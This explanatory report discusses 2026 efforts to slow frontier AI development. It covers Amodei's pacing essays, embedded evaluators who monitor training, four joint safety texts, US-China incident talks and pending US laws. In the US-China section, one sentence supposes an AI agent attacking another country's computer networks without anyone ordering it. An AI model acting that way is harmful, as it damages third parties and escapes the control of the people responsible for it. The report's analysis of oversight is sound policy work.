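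ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes how Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. He argued that each side would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast".

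Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that rival CEOs Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day. Altman also promised to match the commitment on embedded evaluators. He later said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

However, only the first step was binding, and it did not require Anthropic to slow down. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) made this criticism on the day the essay appeared, noting that the only thing Anthropic had agreed to do on its own was let others watch it. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, the proposal was either a bid to shape regulation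 in their own favour or an election stunt. Anthropic's six-week delay in November partly met his challenge.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, objected that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. The summer's pauses partly support him, since nobody ordered OpenAI or Anthropic to stop. But those incentives are strongest for damage that people can trace to one company and weaker for a disaster that would ruin everyone, because a company that slows down bears the whole loss and gets only part of the benefit. Incidents also serve as warnings only if the first serious one is small enough to recover from.

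President Trump dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" at the United Nations in September, Fladgate reports. His administration also objects to slowing down because it does not want the United States to lose its lead over China. Amodei partly agrees, writing that Chinese projects will overtake democratic countries if those countries slow down by more than their lead. The limit may be less strict, since the leading state in Gan's main example could pause for twice as long as its lead.

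By 30 November OpenAI and Anthropic were both asking for binding rules. In his second essay, Amodei proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Under his proposal, states could set stricter rules, and companies that complied could still be sued. OpenAI argued that shared standards would keep cautious developers from falling behind. It said it often has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, which is the problem of trust in the assurance game.

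Fladgate reports that the two companies were also negotiating a legally binding agreement to stress-test each other's models. It would cover only models already on the market, so it could expose unsafe products but not a company secretly pulling ahead.

### What embedded evaluators can see

Embedded evaluators are the part of Amodei's plan that matters most for keeping a promise to slow down. With access to the company's offices and systems, they might notice that a training run had started early or that engineers had begun to penalise a model's written reasoning, whereas testing a finished model reveals nothing about how fast the next one is coming. Amodei wants evaluators to assess the training process as well as the finished model, check whether a developer keeps its commitments, and report incidents. He compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.

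Anthropic's terms let evaluators publish their conclusions without its editorial control. The company can remove sensitive information but cannot cut a finding because it is unfavourable. Evaluators can help sustain an agreement only if they can publish such findings, since rivals cannot respond to a breach they don't hear about. But the details rivals would most want to know, such as the date of the next training run, are also the easiest for a company to call sensitive.

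Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, and METR and Redwood's findings at OpenAI show that outsiders with access can discover serious weaknesses. But the blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has provided the full employee-like access it promised, because each has intellectual property to protect. Coe and Vaynman found the same difficulty in arms control, where inspections can also expose secrets. A company has more ways to protect its secrets than a state at war, since it can make evaluators sign contracts, sue them if they leak, and bar them from working for a competitor.

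If a developer pays its evaluators and can choose and dismiss them, they have a reason to be lenient, as some ship inspectors were. A bank, by contrast, cannot dismiss its government supervisor. In his first essay, Amodei called on governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, but until a government does so, the arrangement depends on each developer's consent.

### Four joint promises

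In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies jointly signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework that set out which risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below those limits.

The Seoul text's promise not to develop a model with intolerable risks is, on paper, the most demanding in any of the joint texts, but each company sets its own limits and decides whether it has exceeded them. Anthropic's change of policy in 2026 shows how little the text constrains its signatories. The company will now pause only when it has a significant lead. That seems to have weakened its promise, but no body exists that could rule on whether Anthropic broke it.

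On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor also checks the monitoring, and an independent board committee oversees the whole system. The Accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it does not specify a common auditor or a single testing method.

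On 3 December the White House announced dates for carrying it out, as CNA (2026) reported. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and "will aim to" have a board committee review its compliance. Outsiders can easily see whether a company has hired an auditor, but a company could meet every deadline without delaying any of its models.

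Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of serious problems and shut down systems that go wrong. They also agreed to develop and follow common technical standards, according to BetaKit. The text sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak.

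The Dumfries House Principles grew out of a meeting that King Charles III held with AI executives in Scotland. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse, 4 December) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the signatories. The ten principles call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and remains under human control. It is unclear whether they are binding.

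| Text | What it requires | Likely cost in speed | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | A public safety framework, and no model whose risks exceed the company's own limits | Possibly high, but each company sets its limits | Mainly the company itself | No formal penalty |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, an internal team, an external auditor and a board committee | Low, since it requires no delay | An auditor that the company hires, and its board | No announced penalty |
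| Paris Call, November 2026 | Some independent testing, early warnings, shutdown and common standards | Low, unless testing delays a release | Independent testers, to an extent that is unclear | Unclear |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Safe, honest and transparent AI under human control | Unclear, because the principles are general | Unclear | Unclear |

The newer texts contain commitments that outsiders can check more easily than the Seoul promise, such as appointing an auditor, but these commitments are less demanding. None of the four texts combines a real loss of speed with an independent check and a penalty. In the inequality used for oil tankers, *c* < *p* × *F*, the companies have kept the burden of compliance (*c*) low where others can observe them, and nobody has yet supplied the penalty (*F*). High compliance with the Accord in January would therefore be weak evidence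 that the same companies would obey a rule that delayed their models by six months.

The texts could still make such a rule easier to introduce. An auditor who already works inside a company can later check it against a stricter standard, and common technical standards would make developers easier to compare. The companies are also planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which could turn general promises into specific tests. Whether any of this happens depends on whether governments or customers penalize companies that fall short.

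### Talks between the United States and China

Developers in either China or the United States could undo a slowdown in the other country. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue, which the American side calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese side calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". They were due to talk again by November. Amodei welcomed the reporting channel in his second essay.

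By December 2026 the dialogue does not appear to have produced any limit on AI development or any right to inspect. A hotline can keep an accident from becoming a military crisis. If an AI agent from one country attacked a computer network in the other, officials could explain that nobody had ordered it. But a government planning a breakout would not report it. The hotline therefore does little to help a rival discover cheating sooner, which a shared pause would require.

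The channel may be most useful as a first step. Fujimoto and Benz suggested that governments might have to exchange information before they could agree on limits, and the channel is a way to do that. It also requires little from either side, so their willingness to set it up is weak evidence that either would give up speed.

### The FRONTIER Act and state law

In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would provide some of what the voluntary texts lack. Assessors would need a government licence, so companies could not use any auditor they liked. The commerce secretary could also issue emergency orders that would bind developers whether or not they had signed a voluntary commitment.

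The bill would not hold developers to a common pace in normal times. A developer could keep racing until its work became imminently dangerous, and officials might disagree about when it had. In Gan's simulations of two states, restrictions that took effect mainly near the end of the race worked less well than an early delay. An emergency power has the same weakness if officials wait for clear evidence before using it.

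The FRONTIER Act does not appear to have become law by December 2026. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, wrote in late November that several bipartisan proposals for audits, incident reports, pre-release tests and shutdown mechanisms were still before Congress. Like the Banks–Schiff bill, the FRONTIER Act will lapse in early January unless it has passed by then.

Some states have moved faster. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. These laws turn some of the voluntary promises into legal duties, including for companies that never signed them. They mostly require developers to disclose and check what they do, so a company could obey all of them without slowing work on its next model.
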